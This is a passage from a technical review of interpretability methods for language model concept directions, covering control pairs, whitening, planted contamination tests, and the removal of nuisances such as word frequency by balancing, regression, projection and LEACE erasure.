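These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a word are not. If "good" is paired with both "superb" and "splendid" to test for frequency, anything peculiar to the vector for "good" affects both scores. If every word contributes an independent random amount with the same variance, the scores of two pairs that share their more frequent word have a correlation of 0.5. The average of k such scores then has variance σ²(k + 1)/(2k), where σ² is the variance of a single score. This never falls below σ²/2, so thirty pairs that all contain "good" give about as precise an average as two independent pairs.

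The problem is easy to overlook when a program generates the pairs. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) took lists of animals, plants and hundreds of other categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They added a plant⇒animal direction to the context vectors of Gemma-2B and computed the change in log odds for every combination of one mammal word and one reptile word. The change averaged −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.22. For plant and animal words, it averaged 5.13. As a fraction of 5.13, the nuisance shift averaged −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

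Each category had at least 50 words. Fifty mammals and fifty reptiles make 2,500 pairs, but the average over those pairs equals the mean reptile score minus the mean mammal score, so it is only as precise as the average of 50 separate pairs. With that precision, the 90 percent interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.04, which still passes at a margin of 0.1. The result is also weaker than it looks because the direction was estimated from the same words, with a method that keeps scores within a category close together. This partly explains why mammals and reptiles scored alike.

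A simple remedy is to average the pairs that share a word and treat each group as one observation. The same problem arises with whole concepts. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) studied 27 concepts in each of 17 language models. Concepts in the same model aren't independent because they share its covariance matrix, so the paper's main test has 17 observations, one per model.

### Lists that cannot detect the shift

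Some lists miss a shift however long they are, or need far more pairs than the table suggests.

The test can miss contamination when the pairs barely change the nuisance. A word that is 0.2 log units rarer than its partner is only 18 percent rarer. On a direction with a shift of 0.5 per unit, such a pair moves by 0.1, and 30 of them have a 15 percent chance of giving a significant result. Pairs two units apart would move by 1, which the test would almost certainly detect. Dividing by the frequency gap makes the problem visible, because the standard error of the shift per unit is then 0.55, larger than the shift itself. Word counts from Wikipedia may not match the model's training text, so it also helps to project the control pairs onto a frequency vector estimated from other words.

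The control pairs may also cover a different range of the nuisance, such as word frequency, than the concept pairs. "He" and "she" occur millions of times in Wikipedia, far more often than most words with a suitable synonym. When Valentini and colleagues made "he" rarer, the scores in their skip-gram embeddings changed mainly for the most frequent words, so a control list of moderately common words would have missed most of the effect.

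Third, the nuisance may interact with the concept. Suppose each unit of rarity raises the scores of female words by 0.5 but doesn't affect the scores of neutral words. A list of neutral synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible" will then show no shift, even though the direction scores rare female words too high. Adding gendered pairs and averaging them separately can reveal the problem, but comparing two halves of a list takes four times as many pairs as estimating the overall average with the same precision.

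Shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the signed average, but they may still show up in the spread. Suppose half of the pairs shift by 0.5 and half by −0.5, with added random noise of standard deviation 0.33. The total standard deviation is then 0.6, and most of what counts as noise in the power calculation is a real response. Placebo pairs of the same size would have a standard deviation of only 0.33.

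Finally, the model may encode the nuisance along several directions. Words can be rare because they are technical or because they are old-fashioned, and the model may encode these two kinds of rarity differently. If the female words on the concept list are old-fashioned and the rare words on the control list are technical, the control pairs can score zero on a badly contaminated direction. Similarly, English and French pairs may not reveal a direction's response to German.

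### The argument that whitening makes everything orthogonal

The causal inner product may give values near zero whatever one measures. It equals the ordinary inner product after whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening and high dimension together account for the orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported in both papers.

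The critics reran the published code on two new sets of categories. The first set was emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites, so the critics expected joy words to score below zero on the sadness vector, but the scores clustered around zero. The second set was nonsense categories, each made of about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These looked as orderly as the animal categories had, and so did categories built from untrained, random word vectors.

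A parent category can be orthogonal to a contrast within it even when the categories mean nothing. Suppose a vocabulary consists of six letters, a to f, in a space with at least six dimensions. Whitening can make their vectors orthogonal and equally long. We can then invent a category "blegg" for a, b and c, with subcategories "lant" for a and "nant" for b. The blegg vector is a + b + c, and its inner product with the difference a − b is 0 because the a and b terms cancel. The theory predicts this same orthogonality for animals and mammals.

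Real vocabularies have more words than the vector space has dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors orthogonal. But random directions are nearly orthogonal anyway, with typical cosines of 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so one should expect a cosine near zero by default.

### How far the argument applies to control pairs

The argument is strongest against tables of cosines. *When Language Representations Interact* treats near-zero cosines between concept directions as a sign that the concepts are approximately separable. Noise makes this reading even riskier, because it lengthens the average difference and so shrinks the cosine. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 whitened dimensions, the difference between two random words has variance 2 along every axis, so noise alone gives the average of 32 differences a length of about 16. Suppose 32 control pairs also share a frequency component of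 length 5, at 60 degrees to the concept direction. Their average score is 2.5, ten times its standard error of 0.25. But the cosine between their average difference and the concept direction is only 0.15, which looks harmless on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average projection is less affected, because we compare it with its standard error and the concept gap rather than with 1. Whitening doesn't by itself hide unbalanced concept pairs, since the frequency shift in the three-axis example was 0.5 even though the axes were orthogonal. But whitening shrinks the response to a nuisance that varies widely across the vocabulary, so a null result under the causal inner product doesn't imply a null result under the Euclidean one.

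The joy and sadness example is a weaker objection than it sounds. If each category has 100 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens, the correlation between being a joy word and being a sadness word is −0.0004, because almost all tokens are neither. An inner product based on the covariance of the vocabulary should therefore make the two nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues also replied that some contexts should make both kinds of word more likely. The critics worry that one could then no longer steer the model both ways. That is true of separate vectors for joy and sadness, since subtracting one does not add the other. But a concept direction from pairs is the difference between the two, so joy words and sadness words get scores of opposite sign on it.

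### Baselines for the causal inner product

One of the criticised authors agreed, in comments on an earlier version of the critique *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, that the original experiments had too few baselines. Park and colleagues added several to the published version of their paper on categories. In one, they randomly shuffled which vector belonged to which word and repeated the analysis. Held-out words in a category projected to about 1 on the category's vector with the real word vectors, and to about 0 with the shuffled ones. Related categories such as mammal and bird had nearly orthogonal vectors after shuffling but similar vectors in the real model, so whitening doesn't make everything orthogonal.

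For the hierarchy, the theory predicts that "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal minus animal", so their cosine should be zero. High dimension alone cannot explain this value. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were only orthogonal to each other and equally long, the cosine would be −0.7, because "mammal minus animal" contains "animal" with a minus sign. But shuffled vectors also gave zero as long as every mammal word was among the animal words, so shared words can produce the result. When Park and colleagues estimated each vector from its own random 70 percent of the words, the cosines for shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, nine times the chance level, while those for real vectors stayed near zero.

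This is good evidence that the geometry reflects meaning, and it disappears under the Euclidean inner product, which favours the causal inner product. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the hierarchical structure from how often words occur near each other, and concludes that the structure is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

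One other check adds nothing. In their first paper, Park and colleagues showed that scores on separable concepts are uncorrelated across LLaMA-2's vocabulary. Writing Σ for the covariance matrix and a and b for two concept directions, the covariance of the scores is

(Σ⁻¹a)ᵀ Σ (Σ⁻¹b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

This is the causal inner product of a and b again, so the check had to agree with the cosines they had already reported.

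Whitening can also expose a lack of additive structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) constructs a representation that isn't a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. It still scores 0.81 out of 1 on a measure of additive structure, because one concept accounts for most of the variance. After whitening, the score falls to 0.51.

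To separate the effect of whitening from the effect of meaning, *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) compares each result with a clone, a set of random vectors that has the same covariance and goes through the same steps. Whitening any set of vectors with its own covariance matrix gives it a mean of zero and an average squared length equal to the number of dimensions, so neither property is evidence about a model.

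Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening helps carry concepts from one language to another. They compared the real covariance matrix with a fake one that had the same eigenvalues (the variance along each main axis) but random axes. Whitening with the real matrix beat no whitening in 50.3 percent of comparisons, and whitening with the fake one did so in 51.0 percent. This does not support the causal inner product, but it is weak evidence against it, because whitening had no visible benefit to explain. For control pairs, one can recompute the nuisance shift with such fake matrices. If they shrink the shift as much as the real matrix does, the small shift is not evidence that the model separates the concept from the nuisance.

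These baselines show what happens by chance, so they can support a positive result. They don't help interpret a null result, which already looks like chance. Finding out whether the test could have detected contamination requires running it on a direction known to be contaminated.

### Planting a known contamination

Planting means deliberately unbalancing the concept pairs by a known amount and checking how much of that imbalance the control pairs detect. For frequency, it works as follows.

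1. Collect a pool of concept pairs and compute the log-frequency gap of each.
2. Draw lists of equal length whose average gaps are, say, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
3. Estimate a concept direction from each list.
4. Score the same control pairs on every direction, using the same balanced concept gap as the denominator.
5. Repeat with new draws, and plot the detected shift against the planted gap.

A rough version is possible even with a few pairs. In the Wikipedia counts, he/she, man/woman and son/daughter have an average log ratio of 0.82, while brother/sister, boy/girl and male/female average −0.03, so the planted difference in rarity is 0.85. The two lists also contain different words, so one should compare them with the other 18 ways of choosing three of the six pairs.

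If the concept and nuisance vectors are orthogonal unit vectors and the test works perfectly, plotting the shift against the planted gap gives a line through the origin with slope 1. If the vectors overlap, the shift is not zero at a planted gap of zero, so the whole curve moves up or down. A slope of 0.4 means the control pairs show only 40 percent of the contamination, so a null result that seems to exclude shifts above 0.18 excludes only those above 0.45. The detection limit is the smallest planted gap that gives a significant shift in 80 percent of the draws. Unlike the power formula, it includes the noise from re-estimating the direction.

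A shortcut for estimating how much contamination the test can miss is to add a multiple of an estimated frequency vector to the concept direction. This checks the arithmetic and the noise, but not whether the control pairs contain the nuisance in the same form as real concept pairs do. If the frequency vector was estimated from the control pairs, the test will detect it by construction.

A flat curve may mean either that the control pairs are insensitive or that the estimation method keeps the nuisance out. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They trained classifiers on generated data in which an irrelevant attribute agreed with the label 90 percent of the time (a correlation ρ of 0.8), then tested them on data in which it agreed half the time. Ordinary logistic regression favours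 directions along which the data vary widely, so it relied heavily on the attribute. Whitening the data first removed most of this dependence.

Their formula for the whitened classifier assumes more noise dimensions than data points. It implies a nuisance shift of ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²), where σ is now the noise in the two informative features. The table compares this shift with that of a mean difference when both features have the same scale.

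| Planted correlation | Mean difference | Whitened classifier, σ = 0.1 | Whitened classifier, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.59 |

With little noise, the classifier's curve is almost flat even though the data is severely imbalanced. This could be because the classifier ignores the nuisance or because the control pairs don't work. Scoring the same pairs on the mean difference distinguishes the two explanations. If the mean difference's curve rises while the classifier's stays flat, the pairs work and the classifier ignores the nuisance.

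But whitening needs enough data. Holstege and colleagues point out that it greatly inflates directions that contain only noise when there are about as many dimensions as data points, and they correct the estimated variances to limit this. The covariance of LLaMA-2's word vectors comes from 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, but someone who whitens the internal vectors of a few hundred texts will need such a correction, or the added noise may hide the shift.

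### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the test should find something, such as a planted direction. Two other positive controls take less work and check different parts of the test.

Projecting the control pairs onto a nuisance direction estimated from other words shows whether the pairs change the nuisance as the model represents it. If "begin" and "commence" score no higher on a frequent⇒infrequent direction than placebo pairs do, their score of zero on the gender direction doesn't show that the gender direction is free of frequency. Park and colleagues' comparison of French and Spanish passages includes this check, because the French⇒Spanish direction separated the passages but the male⇒female direction did not.

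A direction that is mostly noise will often have an average score close to zero on the control pairs, because it doesn't respond to anything in particular. Held-out concept pairs can expose such a direction because it will fail on them, as thing⇒part did in LLaMA-2.

### Negative controls in other fields

Control pairs are a form of negative control, a check for an effect where there should be none. Suppose epidemiologists find that old people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter. They can then look at deaths from injuries, which the vaccine cannot prevent. If the vaccinated people also die less often from injuries, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with. Economists run similar checks, called placebo tests. They look for the effect of a law in the years before it was passed, and finding one suggests that something other than the law caused it.

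Failing a negative control can refute a study design, but passing one cannot verify it, because the control detects only the biases that affect it. For example, comparing injury deaths can reveal that vaccinated people are more careful, but it may not reveal that people who are already dying rarely get vaccinated. Similarly, if frequency pairs are sound, they can refute the claim that a direction measures only gender, but passing the test does not rule out connotation or any other nuisance.

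*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a test for algorithms that inform decisions such as university admissions. The test asks whether an algorithm predicts legitimate outcomes better than it predicts something it should not, such as an applicant's race or gender. The starting assumption is that the algorithm does not, and the data must show otherwise, as in an equivalence test. In Coston's admissions example, the data were enough to reject this assumption for gender but not for race. The result for race is inconclusive because the algorithm may be at fault or there may be too little data.

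Coston draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, in which passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw had there been one. Power calculations and planting estimate that probability. If a test with 30 control pairs detects a planted frequency gap of 0.3 in 80 percent of draws, a null result is fair evidence against a gap of that size. At 15 percent, a null result is almost as likely with the gap as without it.

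## Removing a measured nuisance by balancing, regression or projection

Suppose control pairs show that a gender direction responds to word frequency. A researcher can balance the concept pairs and average again, correct the average by regression, project frequency out of the direction, or erase frequency from the model's vectors before computing any direction. Balancing and regression correct for unbalanced pairs, but not for overlap between the concept and nuisance vectors. Projection and erasure remove both effects, but if the vectors overlap, they also remove part of the concept. All four methods work only on nuisances that someone has identified and measured.

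### Balancing the concept pairs

Write dᵢ for the difference vector of concept pair i and gᵢ for its gap in the nuisance. To balance the pairs, one chooses weights that satisfy

Σ wᵢ = 1 and Σ wᵢgᵢ = 0

and uses Σ wᵢdᵢ as the concept direction. The concept vector u then enters with a weight of one and the nuisance vector v with a weight of zero.

The simplest method is to drop pairs. In the Wikipedia counts, the female words in son/daughter, boy/girl and male/female are rarer by only 0.01 on average, so these three pairs are balanced. But averaging three pairs instead of six doubles the variance of the noise. Unequal weights waste less:

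| Pair | Rarity gap | Weight in the plain average | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| he / she | 1.21 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| man / woman | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| son / daughter | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| brother / sister | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| boy / girl | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| male / female | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

With these weights the frequency gap is zero, and the average is as precise as a plain average of about 3.9 pairs. But male/female now has over a third of the weight, so anything peculiar to that pair, such as its clinical tone, affects the direction more. Balancing for frequency can unbalance something else, so the gaps in the other nuisances are worth recomputing with the new weights.

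### Regressing the differences on the gap

Regression treats each difference vector as a constant part plus a part proportional to the gap:

dᵢ = a + gᵢb + eᵢ

Least squares, applied to each coordinate separately, gives

b̂ = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)dᵢ / Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² and â = d̄ − ḡb̂

where d̄ and ḡ are the plain averages. The slope b̂ estimates how much the difference changes per unit of rarity. The intercept â estimates the difference between a male and a female word of equal frequency, and it becomes the new concept direction.

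The intercept is itself a weighted average of the pairs, with weights

wᵢ = 1/n − ḡ(gᵢ − ḡ) / Σ(gⱼ − ḡ)²

These are the balancing weights in the table. If every pair is equally noisy, they give the least noisy average of any weights that balance the list. Regression is therefore an efficient way to balance a list without dropping pairs.

It works only if the gaps vary from pair to pair. With n pairs whose gaps have mean ḡ and standard deviation s, the intercept is as precise as a plain average of

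n / (1 + ḡ²/s²)

pairs. For 30 pairs with a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, that is only 1.8 pairs, because the regression has to extrapolate from gaps around 1 to a gap of zero. If every pair has the same gap, the concept and the nuisance always change together and no regression can separate them. This is why the researchers in the experiment on taboo and expected behaviour had to reassign the answer letters.

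### Projecting the nuisance direction out

Projection uses the control pairs. If n is their average difference, the adjusted concept direction is

c′ = c − (⟨c, n⟩ / ⟨n, n⟩) n

which is orthogonal to n. Suppose that u and v have length one and cosine r, that the concept pairs have a gap of g, and that the control pairs recover v exactly. The unadjusted direction is then u + gv, and projection turns it into

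u + gv − (r + g)v = u − rv

The gap cancels, so projection works even when every concept pair has the same gap, and it doesn't require measuring the gaps. But projection also subtracts rv, which was not an error in the word list.

The case with balanced pairs and a cosine of 0.5 shows the difference between regression and projection most clearly. Regression leaves u unchanged because there is no gap to correct. Projection gives u − 0.5v, which has length 0.866. A change in the concept that moved the score by 1 before projection now moves it by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, or by 0.866 if the vector is rescaled to length one.

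| Gap g | Cosine r | Nuisance shift before | After regression | After projection | Response to the concept after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.866 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.866 |

If the concept and nuisance directions have cosine r, projecting out the nuisance reduces the response to the concept to √(1 − r²) of its original size. The service and food directions in Klein's restaurant reviews had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so projecting food out of the service direction would leave 76% to 56% of the response to service. If the noise in the scores stayed the same, it would take 1.7 to 3.2 times as many reviews to measure a difference in service with the same precision.

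That drawback may be acceptable for a measurement, because the score now stays the same when only the food changes. For steering at an earlier layer, u is still the better choice, because adding the projected vector would also lower the nuisance.

Projection and scoring need to use the same inner product. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the gender vector (1, 0) and the frequency vector (1, 1) were orthogonal under the causal inner product, so a causal projection changes nothing. A Euclidean projection turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). On this new direction, the control pair has a Euclidean shift of 0 but a causal shift of −0.5. Projecting with the Euclidean inner product and scoring with the causal one would therefore add a frequency shift to a direction that had none.

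### Removal by control pairs in speaker recognition

Engineers who build systems to recognise people by their voices have long used pairs that differ only in a nuisance, such as two recordings of the same person made on different telephones, in different rooms or in different languages. Nuisance attribute projection, which goes back to *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* (Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell, 2004), estimates directions from such differences and projects them out. It requires knowing who is speaking but not which telephone each person used, just as control pairs for a gender direction require knowing that gender stays fixed.

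*NAP and WCCN* (Kajarekar and Stolcke, 2007) compares two methods for reducing variation between recordings of the same speaker. Both start from the within-speaker covariance matrix, which describes that variation. Nuisance attribute projection (NAP) deletes the directions that vary most, while within-class covariance normalization (WCCN) scales every direction down according to how much it varies.

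Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, applied the projection to speakers who switch languages. The system represents each recording by a vector with 256 coordinates, and the removal takes three steps:

1. Average each speaker's vectors in each language, subtract the averages for two languages, and scale the difference to length one.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences over all speakers and language pairs, and make its k leading eigenvectors the columns of a matrix V.
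3. Replace every vector e by (I − VVᵀ)e, where I is the identity matrix.

Unlike an average, the eigenvectors capture several directions at once. Switching from English to German may not move a voice the same way as switching from English to French, and the differences could cancel in an average. Word frequency may also need more than one direction if a model encodes rare technical words and rare old-fashioned words along different directions.

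Removing 30 directions lowered the equal error rate on the development speakers from 2.70 to 2.18 percent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Removing 50 directions gave a slightly worse result, which Hosseini-Kivanani attributes to the later directions overlapping more with information about the speaker.

That 19 percent improvement is probably too optimistic. According to the method section, the language directions came from the development speakers, and the number 30 came from trials with the same speakers. On new speakers in 38 new languages, the score improved by 6 percent, from 8.92 to 8.40. The new languages may also account for part of the gap between 19 and 6 percent. A second measure, which assumes that only one trial in a hundred is a true match, got worse on the development speakers, from 0.64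 to 0.73.

### Erasing the nuisance from the vectors

Erasure changes the model's vectors instead of the concept direction. The standard linear method is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a single nuisance, it replaces each vector x by

x′ = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the mean of the vectors, Σ their covariance matrix, and δ their covariance with the nuisance. The new vectors have zero covariance with the nuisance. On the data used for the estimate, no linear classifier can therefore predict the nuisance better than by always giving the same answer.

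For word vectors, Σ is Cov(γ), so δᵀΣ⁻¹x is the causal inner product of δ and x. LEACE therefore removes δ from every word vector by causal projection. Averaging the differences of the erased vectors gives the same concept direction as removing δ from the original average. The two procedures can give different results if the next step is to train a classifier, because the classifier can use anything the erasure leaves behind.

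If the concept and the nuisance are correlated in the data, δ contains part of the concept. In reviews where praise for the food and praise for the service agree 90 percent of the time, the difference between the average vectors for good and bad food is v + 0.8u. Removing this difference would also remove much of the service direction. Computing the difference separately among reviews with good service and reviews with bad service avoids this problem, and Klein erased nuisances this way.

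Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared LEACE with other ways of choosing what to remove. They applied each method to the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, then tested how well a new linear classifier could still predict gender. Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5 percent of the time.

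| What they removed | Accuracy on gender afterwards |
|---|---|
| nothing | 99.1% |
| the direction of a logistic regression | 98.7% |
| the covariance with the gender label | 58.6% |
| the LEACE direction | 58.6% |

For two classes, the covariance between the vectors and the label points along the difference between the class means. A classifier's direction is a poor choice for removal because it is chosen to separate the classes, not to match the direction in which gender shifts the vectors. Projecting a frequency classifier's direction out of a gender direction could therefore leave most of the frequency contamination in place.

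How much erasing one attribute affects another depends on which one is erased. When Naowarat and colleagues erased gender with LEACE, the error in predicting which of 28 professions a person had rose from 25.3 to 26.5 percent. When they erased profession, the error in predicting gender rose from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. Erasing 28 professions removes many more directions than erasing two genders, so it is more likely to remove other information too.

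### How noise leaves part of the nuisance behind

Researchers usually count words in one corpus while the model learned from another, so the measured frequency gaps contain errors. Suppose each measured gap is the true gap plus an independent error. The regression slope then shrinks by the factor

λ = Var(true gap) / [Var(true gap) + Var(error)]

If the true slope is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, the estimated slope is 0.35. With a mean gap of 1, the contamination is 0.5 but the regression subtracts only 0.35, so 0.15 remains. Adding pairs makes the estimate of 0.35 more precise but does not bring it closer to 0.5.

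Selecting balanced pairs by the same noisy counts does no better. If the errors and the true gaps are normally distributed, pairs with a measured gap of zero still have an average true gap of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so their contamination is again 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

A second corpus lets us estimate λ. If the errors in the two corpora are independent and equally large, λ is the correlation between the two sets of gaps, and dividing 0.35 by 0.7 recovers the true slope of 0.5. The correlation must be computed over the gaps of the concept pairs, because word frequencies in two corpora may match closely across the whole vocabulary even when the much smaller difference between "brother" and "sister" does not.

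Projection doesn't use the measured gaps, so these errors don't affect it, but it needs an accurate nuisance direction. If the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one and its error is unrelated to the concept direction, projection leaves 1 − c² of the contamination, or 19 percent when c is 0.9.

Short lists can do much worse. In the earlier example from LLaMA-2's whitened space, 32 control pairs shared a frequency component of length 5, while noise added a component of length 16 to their average. The squared cosine is

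5² / (5² + 16²) = 0.09

so projecting out this average would leave 91 percent of the contamination. Removing 90 percent of it would take about 2,950 pairs. These figures treat the two words in a pair as no more alike than random words, so real synonyms would need fewer. Even so, a list that is long enough to detect a shift can be much too short to remove it.

A word-frequency direction can also be estimated from the whole vocabulary, because every word in it has a frequency. A direction estimated from all 32,000 tokens contains much less noise than one from 32 control pairs, but it also includes whatever else tends to go with rarity, such as being a French word in a mostly English model. The control pairs measure a more specific difference.

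### What linear adjustment can leave

These formulas all assume that the nuisance has a linear effect. Suppose a component of the word vectors is large for very common and very rare words, and small in between. If the distribution of log frequency is symmetric, this component has no covariance with log frequency, so LEACE leaves it untouched. A concept direction that includes the component will still score very common and very rare words too high. To check for this, one can plot the control words' adjusted scores against their frequency instead of looking only at the average shift.

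Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, used a related adjustment in a model that reads molecules written as strings of tokens. They wanted directions for chemical properties that did not merely reflect the form of the string. Their nuisances were the string's length, its numbers of branch and ring tokens, and how varied its tokens were. They first predicted each property from these four measures by linear regression. They then trained a new linear probe on the part that the regression could not explain:

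adjusted property = property − prediction from the four measures

The number of non-hydrogen atoms is almost perfectly correlated with string length. After the adjustment, the share of its variance that the probe could predict fell from 0.98 to 0.66. For the fraction of carbon atoms with only single bonds, the share fell only from 0.90 to 0.83, so most of what the first probe had predicted was not a linear effect of the four measures.

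The adjustment also made the property directions more nearly orthogonal to the nuisance directions, but their median alignment stayed above that of random directions. Elabid and colleagues conclude that the adjustment does not separate the two completely. But the remaining alignment does not necessarily mean that the scores still correlate with the nuisances. If a linear probe can predict a nuisance perfectly, the adjusted property's predictions are uncorrelated with that nuisance on the data used for fitting, even if the two directions have a nonzero Euclidean cosine. The cosine can be nonzero because the model's vectors vary more along some axes than others.

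More worryingly, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) predicted 93 percent of the variance in the adjusted atom count, compared with 66 percent for the linear probe. Some of this is probably real information about the molecule, but some may be a nonlinear effect of string length that the linear regression did not remove. The steering tests cannot settle the question because they used the directions from before the adjustment.

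### Removing too much

Over-adjustment means removing part of the concept along with the nuisance. Overlap is one cause, and faulty control pairs are another. Suppose the gender direction is clean, so that it equals u, and u and v are orthogonal. But the rare words in the control pairs are also slightly more feminine than the common ones, so their average difference is v + 0.3u. Projecting this out of u gives

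(u − 0.3v) / 1.09

The direction's nuisance shift was zero before and is now −0.3, but the faulty control pairs score zero on it. New pairs with the same fault would also score zero, so the final test should include control pairs from a different source.

A similar problem arose in speaker recognition with joint factor analysis, an older method that models the speaker and the recording channel in separate spaces. Kanagasundaram (2013) reports that Dehak and colleagues found some information about the speaker in the channel space. Discarding that space therefore also discards some of the information that distinguishes speakers.

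Removing more directions makes such losses more likely. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to erase the speaker's identity from HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional vectors. They used speech from 1,172 speakers to estimate what to remove, then trained classifiers to recognise 40 other speakers and 39 speech sounds.

| Directions removed | Accuracy on speakers | Error on speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
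| none | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Always guessing the most common speaker gives 2.7 percent accuracy. Removing 300 directions brings speaker accuracy most of the way down to that level and does little harm to the speech sounds. Going from 500 to 700 lowers speaker accuracy by another three points but more than doubles the error on sounds. For a gender direction, one could likewise plot the nuisance shift and the response to held-out concept pairs against the number of nuisance directions removed.

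Over-adjustment also happens when someone removes an attribute that belongs to the concept. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, where they looked for properties of texts that predict which ones people prefer. Before treating a property as spurious, they checked whether it reflected something outside the text, such as the time of day of a post, and whether it was linked to other properties. First-person language, for example, may only be a sign of a popular genre. They also had a language model judge whether the property was a real quality of the text.

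### Forcing many directions to be orthogonal

Instead of removing one nuisance at a time, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjusted all their concept directions together. They worked with image classifiers and the 40 labelled attributes of the CelebA photographs. Their training objective was

L = L_fit + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept directions, so when each has length one, the entries of CCᵀ are their cosines. The first term rewards directions that fit their own labels, and the second penalises every nonzero cosine between two directions.

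Starting from existing directions, the method made them nearly orthogonal within 300 passes, with little loss in average AUROC. Values of the weight α between 0.0001 and 1 gave orthogonal directions without a loss in average AUROC. Much larger values made average AUROC collapse, because the directions only had to be orthogonal and no longer had to fit the labels. The effect also differed between attributes. The direction for pale skin became more accurate, while the one for being young lost the most accuracy.

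This penalty moves both directions in an overlapping pair. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so making them orthogonal by moving both equally turns each by 15 degrees. Each direction's response to its own concept then falls from 1 to 0.966. Projection would turn one direction by 30 degrees, reducing its response to 0.866, and leave the other unchanged. Sharing the change makes sense when both are concepts of interest, but not when one is a nuisance whose direction is already well estimated.

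Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether the new directions remove a concept better. They trained a model to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40 percent of the blond images and 0.5 percent of the others, so the model learned to rely on the timestamp. They also put a white box in 50 percent of the images with a timestamp and 10 percent of those without. Subtracting the original timestamp direction at inference helped slightly on images with a timestamp but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones, while subtracting the new, orthogonal direction worked well on both.

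The directions for the box and the timestamp overlapped here because the researchers had placed both in the same images, so separating the directions corrected an imbalance. The experiment gives less reason to separate the directions of attributes that really are related, such as approval of the food and approval of the service, because the penalty would remove shared meaning from both.

### Testing the adjusted direction on new pairs

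If the control pairs supplied the direction n that a projection removed, testing the result on them is pointless. Their average difference is n, so their average score is

⟨c′, n⟩ = ⟨c, n⟩ − (⟨c, n⟩ / ⟨n, n⟩)⟨n, n⟩ = 0

This holds for any list, even one of random word pairs. In the LLaMA-2 example, the average score of the 32 pairs would fall from 2.5 to exactly 0, but new frequency pairs would still score about 2.3.

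The same mistake can occur with LEACE. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the erasure and trained the speaker classifier on the same data, speaker accuracy fell to 2.7 percent, the level expected from guessing. In their standard test, they estimated the erasure on 40 speakers and the classifier had to recognise 40 others, which it did with 54.4 percent accuracy. New speakers are a hard case, because their voices can differ in ways that the first 40 did not. But the erasure also left 29.6 percent accuracy on speech sounds, against 7.8 percent for guessing, even though the same 39 sounds occurred in both sets.

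Researchers with too few control pairs for a separate test set can use cross-fitting. With 30 pairs, they could make five groups of six, estimate the nuisance direction from four groups, remove it from the concept direction, and score the fifth group on the result. Repeating this for each group scores every pair on a direction it did not help adjust. Pairs that share a word belong in the same group. The scores are slightly pessimistic because the final direction can use all 30 pairs.

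Balancing and regression use only the concept pairs, so they don't have this problem with control pairs. Recomputing the average gap of the reweighted concept pairs is a pointless check for these methods, because that gap has to be zero.

### How much adjustment helped Klein's probes

Klein trained erased probes on the same unbalanced texts as the standard probes. For each value of the target, Klein computed the average difference between texts with and without the nuisance, projected out both differences, and then fitted a logistic regression. The table gives the nuisance shifts in Qwen2.5-7B for the probes that were most accurate on development data.

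| Target and nuisance | Standard, 90% agreement | Erased, 90% agreement | Standard, balanced | Erased, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opinion of service, opinion of food | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
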